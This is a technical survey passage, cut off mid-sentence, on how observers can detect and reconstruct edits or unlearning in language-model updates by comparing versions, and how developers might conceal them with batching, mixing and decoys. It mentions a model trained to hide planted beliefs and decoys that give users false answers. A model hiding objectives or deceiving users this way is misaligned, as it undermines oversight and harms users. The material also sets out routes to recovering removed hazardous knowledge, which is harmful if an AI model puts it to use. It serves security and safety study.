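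The test needs many trials, each with a new target and new accompanying changes. When Sun and colleagues edited one fact at a time, they averaged each result over five runs. On two of their models, the observer ranked the right kind of fact first 60% of the time, or in three of five runs. That is consistent with a true rate from about 15% to 95%. Even if the observer failed every time, a developer would need about 60 trials to be reasonably confident that the success rate was below 5%. Producing that many updates of a frontier model would be expensive, so developers would probably test smaller models and accept some doubt about whether the results carry over.

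Repeated trials also help because learning more can raise an observer's entropy, as Diaz, Troncoso and Danezis (2007) point out in *Does Additional Information Always Reduce Anonymity?* Suppose the observer of the 20 changes gives one of them a 0.62 probability of being the target, then finds proof that it was not. Nineteen equally likely candidates remain, and entropy rises from 2.57 to 4.25 bits. Averaging over everything the observer might find removes this effect.

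Since developers may want to hide the fact of a removal, its subject or its content, each secret needs its own score:

- **The fact of a removal.** Some of the test updates should contain only ordinary changes. The score is how often the observer correctly reports a removal, together with how often they report one that never happened.
- **The subject.** The score is how often the right subject comes first or in the top five, compared with the guesses of someone who has not seen the update.
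- **The content.** The score is how much of the removed knowledge the observer can actually reconstruct.

These scores can differ widely. In the test where Sun and colleagues' observer found 99% of the edited names, it ranked the right kind of fact (where a person lives, for example) first only 51% of the time and recovered the original answer on the first try 32% of the time. Sun and colleagues did not measure whether an observer could tell that any edit had happened.

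Testers may prefer harmless targets, such as FUMA's invented authors, so that a successful attack exposes nothing dangerous. But nobody would think an invented author more worth hiding than any other fact, so such a test does little to measure how much background knowledge helps an attacker. Including some real subjects that people consider sensitive would be better. A developer that updates its models often should also test several updates together, because Sweeney showed that joining two k-anonymous tables can identify people.

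#### Finding every change and finding the target

The 99% figure measures *recall*, the share of all the edited names that the observer found. Recall suits Sun and colleagues' purpose because they treat every edit as private. But a developer that uses batching may not mind if observers find 99 harmless changes, so long as they cannot tell which of the 100 changes is the target.

An observer can therefore have high recall without knowing which change was the target. If they find nearly all of 100 equally plausible changes, their first guess at the target is still right only about 1% of the time. An observer who finds only one of the 100 changes has a recall of 1%, but if that change is the target, the batch has failed to hide it. This could easily happen if the developer removed the target more thoroughly than it made the other changes, because FUMA found that further unlearning made a target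 stand out more.

Averages have the same weakness, because they can hide a failure to conceal one name. Sun and colleagues also measured concealment by the average position of the 100 edited names in the observer's ranking of 2,000. Without a defence, the average was 50.83, and a perfect attack would score 50.5. A defence could push that average into the hundreds and still leave the most sensitive name in first place. Testers should therefore choose one target before each trial and record its position.

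Recall still matters, because an observer with a full list of changes can then ask which ones a developer would want to hide. If one of the 100 changes is 31 times as plausible as each of the others, the observer's first guess will be right 24% of the time.

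## Mixing unrelated training into the update

Experiments on content added to models suggest that unrelated training in the same update can sometimes hide a small change. It gives little protection against an observer who compares how the old and new versions predict particular phrases. It does more to hide the general subject of a change, and it helps most when it comes after the change and the developer never releases the version in between. If the change removes knowledge, though, later training could bring that knowledge back.

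### Scoring the difference between two versions

Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, studied what an observer can learn by querying a language model before and after an update. Their models were tiny by today's standards, and one was about the right size to suggest words on a phone keyboard. Their *differential score* measures how much more probable the words of a phrase are under one version than under the other. For a phrase of words t₁ to tₙ, it is

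DS = Σ [p′(tᵢ) − p(tᵢ)],

where p′(tᵢ) is the probability that the version trained on the phrase gives word tᵢ after reading the words before it, and p(tᵢ) is the probability from the version that never saw the phrase. A five-word phrase can score at most 5. A score of 3 means that each word's probability is higher by 0.6 on average. After a deletion the older version is the one that saw the text, so the observer subtracts the other way round.

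The observer can find the phrase without knowing it in advance. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ different five-word phrases, which is far too many to score, so the team used beam search, which builds phrases one word at a time. The search starts with all 10,000 single words, tries every next word after each of them, and keeps the 5,000 two-word phrases with the highest scores. It extends those the same way, keeps the best 2,500 three-word phrases, and continues until the phrases are long enough. The search can miss a phrase that opens with common words, because their probabilities hardly differ between versions. It also needs fresh queries to both versions, so an observer who had only saved some of a retired model's answers could not run it.

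To test the search against a known answer, the researchers planted phrases in their training data. For example, they added "NASA used deadly carbon devices" to about 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, then trained one version of the model on the comments alone and another on the comments and the phrase. In most such tests, across three datasets, the planted phrase scored higher than anything else the search found.

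They then added real messages from an online discussion group about Middle East politics. The sentence "Turkey searched an American plane" appeared six times in the messages and never in the comments. Given the word "Turkey", the search ranked this sentence second. A similar search that used only the new version did not rank it in the top 10,000. The search also found phrases such as "West Bank peace talks" that never appeared in the messages but revealed their subject.

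### Adding more data to the update

To test whether other data would hide the planted phrase, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues split the Reddit comments into parts. They trained the old version on one part and used the rest as extra data for the new version, along with the phrase. The table shows the NASA phrase's score with 50 planted copies and with 5, and gives the amount of extra data as a percentage of the old version's training data.

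| How the team trained the new version | Extra data | Score with 50 copies | Score with 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch on everything | None | 3.04 | 0.23 |
| From scratch on everything | 20% | 3.03 | 0.22 |
| From scratch on everything | 50% | 3.03 | 0.22 |
| From scratch on everything | 100% | 3.04 | 0.23 |
| Continued from the old version | 20% | 3.56 | 0.52 |
| Continued from the old version | 50% | 3.25 | 0.34 |
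| Continued from the old version | 100% | 3.27 | 0.46 |
| Continued, then trained again on other comments | 100% | 0.26 | 0.01 |

When the team retrained from scratch, extra data made almost no difference to the score. They were dividing up a fixed set of comments, so every retrained version learned from the same text, and only the old version's share of it changed. The old version had never seen the phrase and presumably gave it a low probability in every case, so the score had little room to change. The result shows that an observer can still find the phrase by comparing two versions with very different training data, but not what would happen if a developer diluted the phrase in a much larger training set.

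*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested that kind of dilution on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The same 80 million tokens of book passages, biographies and test questions were inserted into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. The models trained on the larger set memorised the inserted text less. The study looked at one version of a model at a time, but comparing two versions would probably also reveal less about a passage that the model had memorised less. However, few developers would use five times as much training data just to hide one change.

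Continued training takes less compute than retraining, but it exposed the planted phrase more at every amount of extra data. The extra data diluted the phrase in continued training, but tripling it only reduced the score from 3.56 to 3.27. With 5 copies of the phrase, the score fell and then rose as more data was added.

Dilution worked better on the real messages about the Middle East. The researchers used a relative score here, which divides each word's increase in probability by its old probability. When they continued training on the messages alone, "Little resistance was offered" scored 215. Mixing in roughly twice as much Reddit text reduced this to 25, and the largest mixture reduced it to 6. "Center for Policy Research", which appears 93 times in the messages, fell only from 277 to 118, and the scores of a few phrases went up.

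Most of the benefit therefore came from the first portion of ordinary text added. The tests with planted phrases could not have shown this, because even their smallest mixture had millions of tokens of comments and at most a few hundred tokens of planted text. Adding more comments to such a mixture changes little.

The extra data in all these tests came from Reddit, like the text the old version had learned from, so it gave the observer few other new phrases to find. If a developer added messages about ice hockey and gardening to the ones about the Middle East, the search would probably find phrases from all three subjects. The observer would still see the Middle East on the list but might not know it was the subject that mattered.

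### Training again before release

The last row of the table shows by far the largest effect. The team continued training on the planted phrase and extra comments, then trained the model again on a fresh set of comments, and compared only this final version with the old one. The final round lowered the score from 3.27 to 0.26 with 50 copies, and from 0.46 to 0.01 with 5 copies. This works only if the developer keeps the intermediate version private, because anyone who had it could compare it with the old one.

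The final round probably helped because models gradually forget data that no longer appears in their training. Wei and colleagues found support for this explanation when they trained six models with 1 billion parameters and inserted the sensitive text at different stages of pretraining. Models could forget text that appeared early and never again, so they recommend putting sensitive data near the start of training.

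However, a low score means that the final version gives the phrase hardly more probability than the old version did, so the model has mostly lost what it learned. That suits a developer who wants the benefit of private emails without the model memorising any one of them, but not one who added something specific and wants the model to keep it.

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues present this second round of training only as a possible defence, and they tested it on one small model and one planted phrase. They also tried differential privacy and limiting how many predictions each query returns, both of which have their own drawbacks.

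### Reading the subject from unrelated text

An observer who only wants to know the subject of an update can look for a different kind of trace. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, for instance that the right oven temperature for cakes is 450 degrees. Others had trained on risky financial advice or bad medical advice, or had learned to keep a word secret in a guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats.

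The observer in these experiments has the weights of both versions but doesn't know the subject of the fine-tuning. They run both versions on the same 10,000 passages of random web text and record the activations in a middle layer for the first five tokens of each passage. They then subtract the old version's activations from the new version's and average the differences over all the passages. Effects that depend on a particular passage tend to cancel out, leaving whatever the fine-tuning adds to every text, including texts unrelated to its subject.

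The team interpreted the average difference, which is a vector, in two ways. They used tools that show which words a vector makes more likely, and for the cake models these words included "culinary" and "masterful". They also added a multiple of the vector to the new model's activations while it answered ordinary questions. When they asked a cake model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with the vector added, it wrote about baking methods.

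The researchers gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which could also ask both versions five questions. It identified the broad subject for 91% of the 33 models, and for 82% without asking any questions. The best agent without the activation differences identified the subject for only 39%, even after asking 50 questions. On details, the agent with the differences scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

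This kind of trace probably comes from overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents slightly better by being biased towards cakes in every context. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation on three models fine-tuned on false facts by undoing only the fine-tuning's effect along the direction of the trace. All three models then predicted the fine-tuning documents less well. Two of them also predicted ordinary web text better, as expected if the bias towards cakes had been making those predictions worse.

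### Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning

If the trace comes from documents that all share a subject, adding other documents should weaken it. The team kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added up to 80,000 passages of ordinary web text. One ordinary passage for every ten documents about the false fact was enough to weaken the trace substantially. With equal numbers of passages and documents, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5.

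A grade of 2 still gives a developer little assurance that the subject is hidden. In the tests on false facts, an agent earned a 2 for naming the core topic and needed specific facts to score higher, so an average of 2 could mean that it named the subject every time and learned nothing else. In one of the three models, words related to the subject never disappeared completely, even with twice as much ordinary text as false text.

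Mixing can also weaken the change itself. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the one-to-ten mixture reduced the trace to the level of an untouched model, but it also weakened the model's belief in the false facts. The other two models lost less of what they had learned. Training on fewer false documents also weakened both the trace and the belief.

In the models that gave harmful advice, by contrast, mixing in ordinary conversations barely reduced the bad behaviour. It weakened the trace but didn't remove it, and an agent with the activation differences still did better than the best agent without them. The effects of mixing therefore vary between updates, and a developer would have to measure for each one how much of the trace and how much of the change survive.

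These results agree with the planted-phrase tests more than they first seem to. In both studies, a model trained only on narrow material showed the clearest traces, and adding some ordinary text to real narrow material reduced them sharply. The studies also measured different things. Mixing makes a model less likely to lean towards cakes when it processes text about football, but it doesn't remove what the model learned about cakes, so an observer who tests cake recipes can still find a difference between the versions. Mixing mainly hinders an observer who has no candidates to test.

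#### A narrow change made last

A large, varied update does not necessarily hide a narrow change. Minder and colleagues took two chat models that had learned false facts and compared them with their original base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. The difference therefore included all of the chat training as well as the false facts. The trace of the false facts became weaker, but the agent's grades did not change significantly.

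Chat training on its own left little or no trace that this method could detect, so the observer saw mainly the narrow change that came last. A developer who removes one capability just before release, after months of varied training, would be using the same order. The team did not test training on the false facts first and on chat afterwards. The planted-phrase results suggest that this would hide the change better but might also make the model forget the facts.

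Real specialist training falls in between. Models trained to interpret biomedical images, food photographs or satellite pictures showed a much fainter trace than those trained on the false facts. The agent could still describe the training in some cases, even though it couldn't show the models any images. The documents in these training sets resembled one another less, which may explain the fainter trace.

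### Better ways to compare two versions

How well mixing works also depends on how the observer compares the versions. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, looked at logits, the raw scores that a model gives every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. For each position in a piece of ordinary text, they calculated

Δ(v) = new version's logit for token v − old version's logit for token v,

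and noted the 100 tokens with the largest increases. They did this for the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts and listed the tokens that came up most often. The observer needs logits for the whole vocabulary but doesn't need to see inside the model.

This method found more relevant words than the activation differences did at every mixture, from pure cake documents to twice as much ordinary text as cake text. It also helped an AI agent earn better grades. The comparison covered only one family of models with 1.7 billion parameters, so the size of the advantage elsewhere is unclear. But a developer who had tested the equal mixture against activation differences alone would have overestimated the protection. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a newer variant that estimates how an activation difference would change the model's final layer, instead of reading the difference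 directly.

Mixing two narrow subjects does not necessarily make them hard to separate either. Kocher and colleagues studied a model that had learned false facts about both cake baking and comments in Python code. They sorted the boosted tokens into groups that tended to rise in the same contexts. One group was about baking, another was mostly about code, and a third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the invented documents. An observer could thus separate the two subjects and also learn something about how the developer had made the training data.

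The same paper includes a larger test on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into which other researchers had put 52 false beliefs, all about what reward models (systems that score AI answers during training) supposedly prefer, such as recipes that contain chocolate. The model was then trained further to hide these beliefs. The list of boosted tokens still included words related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. When the team used Spanish or multilingual text instead of English, words for colours also appeared, because one belief concerned colour words in Spanish answers.

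This experiment is the closest of these to a batch of changes, and it had the homogeneity problem. The list pointed to only some of the 52 beliefs, but its most prominent tokens were forms of "AI", which revealed what all 52 had in common.

### What may differ for removals

All of these experiments added something to a model. A removal could leave a fainter trace on unrelated text, because the developer is not training the model to favour a subject. Many unlearning methods also mix in ordinary training. RMU, for example, penalises changes to the activations on harmless text, which is where an observer would look for an average difference.

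That built-in mixing has not been enough to hide removals from other detection methods. FUMA's unlearning runs also included ordinary training, and the gradient ratio still identified the target. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtracted the old weights from the new ones and found the main directions of the change. They then checked whether a question produced unusual activations along those directions. In three models that had undergone unlearning, this flagged between 36% and 95% of questions about the erased subjects. An observer would still have to think to ask about the right subject, but would then get a signal even if the model's answer looked normal.

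Zhong and Raghunathan applied the same method to three widely used chat models and found signs of particular training priorities, including mathematical problem solving, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Activation differences had shown little after chat training, so a developer can't conclude from one method's failure that broad training hides a large update's contents from every method.

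Some unlearning also suppresses facts more than never learning them would. In *Compared to What?* (2026), unlearned models gave the forgotten answers a much lower probability than a model that had never learned those facts. The probabilities of answers about people or things that none of the models had learned about changed much less. The unusually low probabilities therefore reveal which facts were removed, and adding ordinary text to the update would not necessarily correct them. Retraining without the target facts should avoid the problem.

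#### Later training can undo the removal

In the planted-phrase tests, the most effective protection was a further round of training, which hid the phrase by making the model forget it. After unlearning, the same process could undo the removal and bring back the hazardous knowledge. This happened when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on Wikipedia, but not when they fine-tuned models trained on filtered data.

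Later training may also erode the removal more easily than the hazardous capability itself. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that models retain specialised data better through later fine-tuning if they already saw some of it during pretraining. A hazardous capability usually comes from pretraining, while unlearning is a short adjustment at the end. A developer who trains on other material after unlearning should therefore check that the capability is still gone, both before and after simulating an attacker's fine-tuning.

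How well the planted-phrase results apply also depends on what the developer removes. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) separates undoing the influence of particular examples from removing a whole concept or behaviour, including instances the developer never listed. The planted phrases are a good model for the first kind of change, such as deleting some documents and retraining. Removing a capability is the second kind, and it may change many phrases slightly, so beam search might return scattered fragments instead of one clear sentence.

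#### Why a successful removal must leave a difference

A removal is harder to hide than an addition for one further reason. Suppose an observer scores a passage about the target by subtracting the new version's probabilities from the old version's. The developer has already released the old version and can't change its probabilities. If the removal works, the new version should assign the passage much lower probabilities, so the score will be high. Unrelated training can lower the score only by raising those probabilities again, which may restore some of the knowledge. A skill that depends on many steps of reasoning might disappear without much change in any single passage's score, but the removal of facts and written procedures would be difficult to hide.

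The developer can still try to make other passages score just as highly. Adding languages or improving coding won't do this directly, because it raises the new version's probabilities, and an observer looking for losses can ignore the gains. Ordinary training also makes a model forget a few things by accident, but those losses may be too small or too scattered to hide a deliberate removal. A batch therefore needs other losses of similar size and plausibility. Model editing can make many such changes at once with little compute.

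## Putting many edits into one weight change

Releasing 100 edits together hides little from an observer who has the weights from before and after. If the developer used either of two common methods for editing many facts at once, the observer can work out the number of edits and identify nearly all of the people or things they concern. Batching gives more protection against an observer who can only query the two versions. A complete list of the edits also does not always show which one the developer wanted to hide.

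### How a batch edit changes the weights

MEMIT, the mass-editing method of Meng and colleagues, changes one weight matrix in each of several neighbouring layers. When a model processes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", each of these matrices receives a vector, called the *key*, that depends mostly on the name. Multiplying the matrix by the key gives another vector, the *value*, which carries information about the person to later layers. To change a fact, MEMIT finds a value that would make the model give the new answer, then alters the matrices so that the key produces a vector close to that value.

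For a batch of N edits, the change to one matrix W is

ΔW = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹.

- K has N columns, and each column is the key for one edit. Kᵀ is the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped.
- R also has N columns. Each one is a *residual*, meaning the value the developer wants for that key minus the value the old matrix gives.
- C summarises the keys that the model uses for everything else. It is the average of kkᵀ over keys k from ordinary text, multiplied by a constant (typically 15,000).
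- The exponent −1 stands for the matrix inverse.

This formula gives the smallest total squared error over the new associations and the ones already stored in W. A larger C protects existing knowledge better but weakens the edits.

The key stays nearly the same whichever fact about a person the developer edits. Sun and colleagues put ten famous names into ten sentences about topics such as birthplace, religion and employer, and found that the activations for each name were very similar across the sentences. An observer can therefore look for the edited names first, without knowing which facts the developer changed.

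### What an observer can read from the change

A standard rule for matrix inverses, the Woodbury identity, turns the MEMIT formula into

ΔW = R (I + KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹ KᵀC⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying both sides by C cancels the C⁻¹ at the end:

ΔWC = [R (I + KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹] Kᵀ.

The observer doesn't know what is in the square brackets, but every row of ΔWC must still be a weighted sum of the rows of Kᵀ, which are the keys of the edited names.

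Suppose a key has only three numbers, and the developer edits one fact about Alice, whose key is (1, 0, 1), and one about Bob, whose key is (0, 1, 1). Let the residuals be (6, 0, 6) for Alice and (0, 6, 6) for Bob, and let C have 1, 1 and ½ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula then gives these matrices:

| Matrix | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ΔW | (2, −1, 2) | (−1, 2, 2) | (1, 1, 4) |
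| ΔWC | (2, −1, 1) | (−1, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 2) |

The observer can first count the edits by finding the *rank* of ΔW, which is its number of independent rows. The third row is the sum of the other two, so the rank is 2. A matrix of this size could have a rank of 3, but this one doesn't because the developer made only two edits.

The observer can then look for the names. In Alice's key and in Bob's, the third number is the sum of the first two. The same is true of any weighted sum of their keys, and so of every row of ΔWC. The rows of ΔW don't have this pattern, so the observer needs C. Other pairs of keys could produce the same pattern, so the observer can't read the two keys directly from the rows, but can run candidate names through the old model and check whether their keys fit. Alice's and Bob's keys fit, but Carol's key, (1, 1, 0), does not.

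In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a key has 14,336 numbers, and 100 edits to different names produce a weight change of rank 100. In practice, even an edited name's key doesn't lie entirely in the space spanned by the rows of ΔWC, because the observer doesn't know the developer's exact sentences. The attack therefore scores each name by the fraction of its key's length that lies in that space. In the example, Alice and Bob score 1 and Carol scores 0.58.

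This also shows why batching obscures the edits so little. Each edit adds only one direction, and the space has thousands. A random vector of 14,336 numbers would score about 0.08 against a batch of 100 edits and 0.26 against 1,000. Real keys resemble one another more than random vectors do, so unedited names will score higher, but still well below the edited names.

### Recovering the edited names

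Sun and colleagues tested this attack, which they call KSTER, on GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). They applied edits in batches of 10, 50 and 100, using both MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a related method that confines the change to directions that the model's existing knowledge does not use. They took the facts from the standard datasets CounterFact, which replaces true answers with false ones, and zsRE, a set of questions and answers.

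The observer worked out the number of edits, N, from the rank of the change in the first edited layer, and picked the N names with the highest scores from the list of 2,000. The team compared this with a second observer, who could see both versions' token probabilities but not their weights. The second observer gave both versions the prompt "The mother tongue of [name] is" and picked the N names for which the predicted next word changed most.

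The table shows each observer's recall on CounterFact.

| Model and method | Weights, 10 edits | Weights, 50 | Weights, 100 | Outputs, 10 edits | Outputs, 50 | Outputs, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3, MEMIT | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3, AlphaEdit | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
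| Qwen 2.5, MEMIT | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5, AlphaEdit | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

With access to the weights, recall stayed between 0.93 and 1.00 on both collections, and larger batches reduced it only slightly. With access to only the outputs, recall fell on every model as the batches grew. On Llama 3, it dropped from 0.96 to 0.68 for MEMIT and from 0.76 to 0.45 for AlphaEdit. Sun and colleagues think the effects of many edits on the outputs overlap, which makes it hard to tell which names the developer edited.

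Batching therefore offers some protection when a developer keeps the weights private, but these figures probably overstate it. Picking 100 of the 2,000 names at random would find only 5% of the edited ones, so even the worst result for Llama 3 is nine times better than chance. The output test was also simple, asking about each person's or thing's mother tongue although the edits concerned many other kinds of fact. An observer who asked several questions about each name, or compared logits as Kocher and colleagues did, might find more of the edited names.

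The observer with the weights also needs C, which a developer might not publish, but they can estimate it by running ordinary text through the old model. For MEMIT, the attack needed only 100 samples to reach its full accuracy, and using Wikipedia or another collection made little difference.

### Recovering the questions and answers

Once the observer has a name, the next step is to find out which fact about it changed. An edit usually makes a model extremely confident in its new answer. Sun and colleagues used this by inserting each name into 1,000 sentence templates, such as "[name] was created in", and measuring the entropy of the next-token probabilities, in other words how unsure the model was of the next word. They scored each template by

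(H − H′) / H′,

where H is the old version's entropy and H′ is the new version's (a tiny constant prevents division by zero). The highest scores go to templates for which an unsure model became almost certain. The observer then gives the old model the best templates and reads off the original answers.

The table shows how often, in percent, this worked for batches of 100 MEMIT edits.

| Facts and model | Template, first try | Template, top 20 | Original answer, first try | Original answer, top 20 |
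|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, GPT-J | 50 | 99 | 35 | 78 |
| CounterFact, Llama 3 | 51 | 94 | 32 | 74 |
| CounterFact, Qwen 2.5 | 47 | 97 | 33 | 81 |
| zsRE, GPT-J | 32 | 83 | 28 | 62 |
| zsRE, Llama 3 | 33 | 76 | 7 | 42 |
| zsRE, Qwen 2.5 | 8 | 55 | 25 | 65 |

Batching gave almost no protection at this stage. On Llama 3 and CounterFact, the right template ranked first 53% of the time with 10 edits, 49% with 50 and 51% with 100. This makes sense because the observer examines one name at a time, and edits to other names hardly affect the result.

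Some misses still revealed a lot about the edit. For the band Anaal Nathrakh, the correct template, about where it was created, ranked only 17th, but several templates above it were also about places, such as the location of the headquarters, so the observer would learn that the edit concerned a location. In other cases the edit worked badly and lowered the model's confidence in its answer, which pushed the correct template close to the bottom of the list.

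A removal might defeat this score more often than these edits did. If the developer makes the model unsure of the answer instead of giving it a new one, entropy rises instead of falling, and the score becomes misleading. An observer who suspected this could also look for large increases in entropy.

### Telling which edit matters

Before the attack, an observer with 2,000 names and 1,000 templates could ask the old model two million questions. The attack narrows these to 100 names with 20 templates each, or 2,000 questions. On Llama 3 and CounterFact, the old model's answers would include the original answer for about three quarters of the edits. Someone who can recognise hazardous knowledge could quickly check them all and find, for example, a single fact about a pathogen among facts about films.

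If all 100 edits seem equally worth hiding, however, even a complete list doesn't reveal the target. The attack's scores don't narrow it down either, because they measure whether the developer edited a name, and every edited name should score close to 1 regardless of its importance.

But the weights do show how strongly the developer edited each name. Multiplying ΔW by Alice's key gives (4, 1, 5), and multiplying it by Bob's gives (1, 4, 5). These vectors are equally long, so neither edit looks more important. If the developer had edited Alice more strongly to make sure the old answer was gone, her vector would be longer. The new answers can also reveal the target, for example if one edit leaves a blank and the other 99 substitute a false answer. To hide the target, the developer therefore needs to make the edits similar in strength and form as well as plausibility.

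That is difficult for a capability, because removing one would probably take many edits about the same few things. Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, point out that edits about the same name share the same key, at least when the words before the name are also the same. A batch with 20 facts about one pathogen and 80 facts about 80 different films could have a rank of 81 instead of 100. The observer would find 20 changed facts about the pathogen and only one about each film, and would know to examine the pathogen first.

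MEMIT also handles many edits about the same subject badly, because it fits several different values to one key. When Dong and colleagues made 100 edits to Llama 3, 99% succeeded if every name was different, but only 38% if they were all about "John Smith". Their version of MEMIT finds a single value that suits all the edits about a name, which raised the 38% to 71%. A developer who needs to remove many facts about one subject may have to use such a method or give up on editing.

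The protection from batching also depends on what the other edits are. If all 100 edits remove private phone numbers, a full list exposes 100 people, even if the observer can't tell which one prompted the update. If all 100 remove real hazards, the batch hides which one worried the developer but gives the observer a list of dangerous subjects to look up in the old model. Batching works best when the other entries look as sensitive as the target but would do no harm if someone found them. Sun and colleagues propose a different defence, *subspace camouflage*, which mixes the keys of unrelated names into the weight change so that the observer's list is wrong.

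### What the attack depends on

The observer in these tests knew the developer's editing method and settings. A developer could keep these secret, but the weights would still give a strong hint. MEMIT alters only one matrix in each of a few neighbouring layers, while fine-tuning usually changes much more of the model.

Other attacks need less information. In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) split the words of a question into tokens in unusual ways, which often made an edited model return to its original answer. They didn't need the old version or the name of the editing method, but they had to know which question to ask. The original answer was among their top five guesses 74.5% of the time. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes a way to infer an edit's new answer from the edited weights alone.

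#### The list of candidates

Adding names to the observer's list reduces accuracy very little, so it matters less that the list was guaranteed to include the edited names. When Sun and colleagues expanded the list from 2,000 names to 10 million, using names from the film database IMDb, recall fell by no more than three percentage points. An observer could therefore include every pathogen, chemical and piece of software they could find, instead of guessing which ones were likely to have been edited.

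Finding the right template was more sensitive to the length of the list. With 10,000 templates instead of 1,000, the share of correct templates in the top 20 fell by at most two points on CounterFact, but by up to 11 on zsRE. Some capabilities, such as skill at planning experiments, aren't tied to a name and so have no obvious key to look for, although for the same reason a developer could hardly remove them with MEMIT.

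#### Larger and more varied updates

Edits might be harder to recover from a batch of several thousand. The matrices that MEMIT edits in Llama 3 output vectors of 4,096 numbers, so the rank of the change cannot exceed 4,096. With more edits than that, the rank no longer equals the number of edits, and the rows of ΔWC no longer span all of the edited keys. Sun and colleagues tested at most 1,000 edits, made in ten rounds of 100, and still recovered at least 95% of the names from the total weight change.

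Their updates also contained only edits. If a developer also trained the model on new data, the training would change the same matrices. The rank of the combined change would then no longer equal the number of edits, and the attack would have to separate the edits' directions from those of the training. It might still succeed if the edits were among the strongest changes, since Zhong and Raghunathan learned what ordinary fine-tuning had changed from the strongest directions in the weights. But a large training run could produce many directions stronger than those of a few edits. Combining edits with training is closer to a normal model update than a batch of edits alone, and it deserves a test.

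#### Unlearning by gradient steps

Gradient ascent and similar unlearning methods don't follow the MEMIT formula. In each step, every token of the training text adds its own small change to a weight matrix. These changes accumulate over many steps, and the activations that produce them shift as the model changes, so no simple calculation can recover a list of names from the final weight difference.

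The weights can still reveal the removed text in other ways. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* describes an attack that searches for text that would explain the difference in weights. It reached more than 80% accuracy in its best results. *TRACE* (2026) describes a search that doesn't need a list of candidates. It starts with the embedding table, which has one row of numbers for each token in the model's vocabulary. Unlearning changes the rows of the tokens it uses, so an observer can compare the old and new tables to get a short list of tokens that may have been in the removed text.

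The attack then builds sentences from those tokens, one token at a time. It scores each sentence by

(P′ − P) / Pᴬ,

where P is the old version's perplexity and P′ is the new version's. Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds a text. A high score goes to a sentence that the old model finds natural and the new one finds strange. The exponent A grows with the length of the sentence, so the search tolerates odd openings but expects longer passages to be fluent.

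On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, *TRACE* reports fully recovering 90% to 96% of the removed texts about invented authors, across six unlearning methods. The conditions favoured the observer because the researchers had fine-tuned the model on the texts shortly before removing them and set the search to look for roughly the right number of texts. A developer could also block the first step by leaving the embedding table unchanged.

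Adding ordinary text to the update should also make that first step less useful, because it would change the rows of many more tokens. But the results suggest that a developer would need a lot of ordinary text. Gradient difference already includes some training on it, and the attack still recovered 92.5% of the removed texts, compared with 95% after plain gradient ascent.

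## Adding decoy changes

A batch protects its target only if some of the other changes look like things a developer would want to hide, and ordinary updates contain few of those. Decoys can make up the shortage. The most convincing decoys are real removals that look about as dangerous as the target, but they may remove useful knowledge from the model or point observers to another hazard. Decoys that only imitate a removal have smaller drawbacks. They can mislead an observer who isn't expecting them, but are probably much less effective against one who is.

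### Three kinds of decoy

Suppose a developer removes a model's knowledge of how to grow a pathogen. As a decoy, it could also remove harmless knowledge, such as how to make an obsolete dye, or alter the weights so that this knowledge only appears to have been removed. Or it could train the model to give false instructions for growing the pathogen, so that users don't notice that anything is missing.

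| Decoy | Main cost | Observer it could fool | Observer it probably won't fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real removal of something harmless | Users lose that knowledge | Someone who finds every change, even from both sets of weights, but can't tell which one matters | Someone who knows what would worry a developer |
| Imitation of a removal's trace in the weights | Side effects on whatever the trace points to | Someone who reads the weight change and stops there | Someone who also asks both versions about each suspect |
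| False content in place of the removed knowledge | Users get confident wrong answers | Someone who sees only the new version's answers | Someone who can ask the old version |

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) draws two requirements for decoys from the long use of deception in computer security, such as fake documents and decoy passwords. An attacker must be unable to tell the decoy from the real thing using the observations they can practically make. The decoy must also remain useful after the attacker learns that the defender uses decoys.

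Decoys that are real removals can still work after that disclosure, because knowing that 19 of 20 removals are decoys doesn't reveal which one isn't. Decoys that only imitate a removal may not, because an observer who has heard of the trick can ask the old and new versions about the dye and see that both can still explain how to make it.

### How plausible the decoys must be

Suppose an update consists of the target and k − 1 decoys, and the observer finds all k changes but can't tell them apart by strength or form. Only their plausibility can help. If the observer finds the target r times as plausible as each decoy, the earlier formula for its probability becomes

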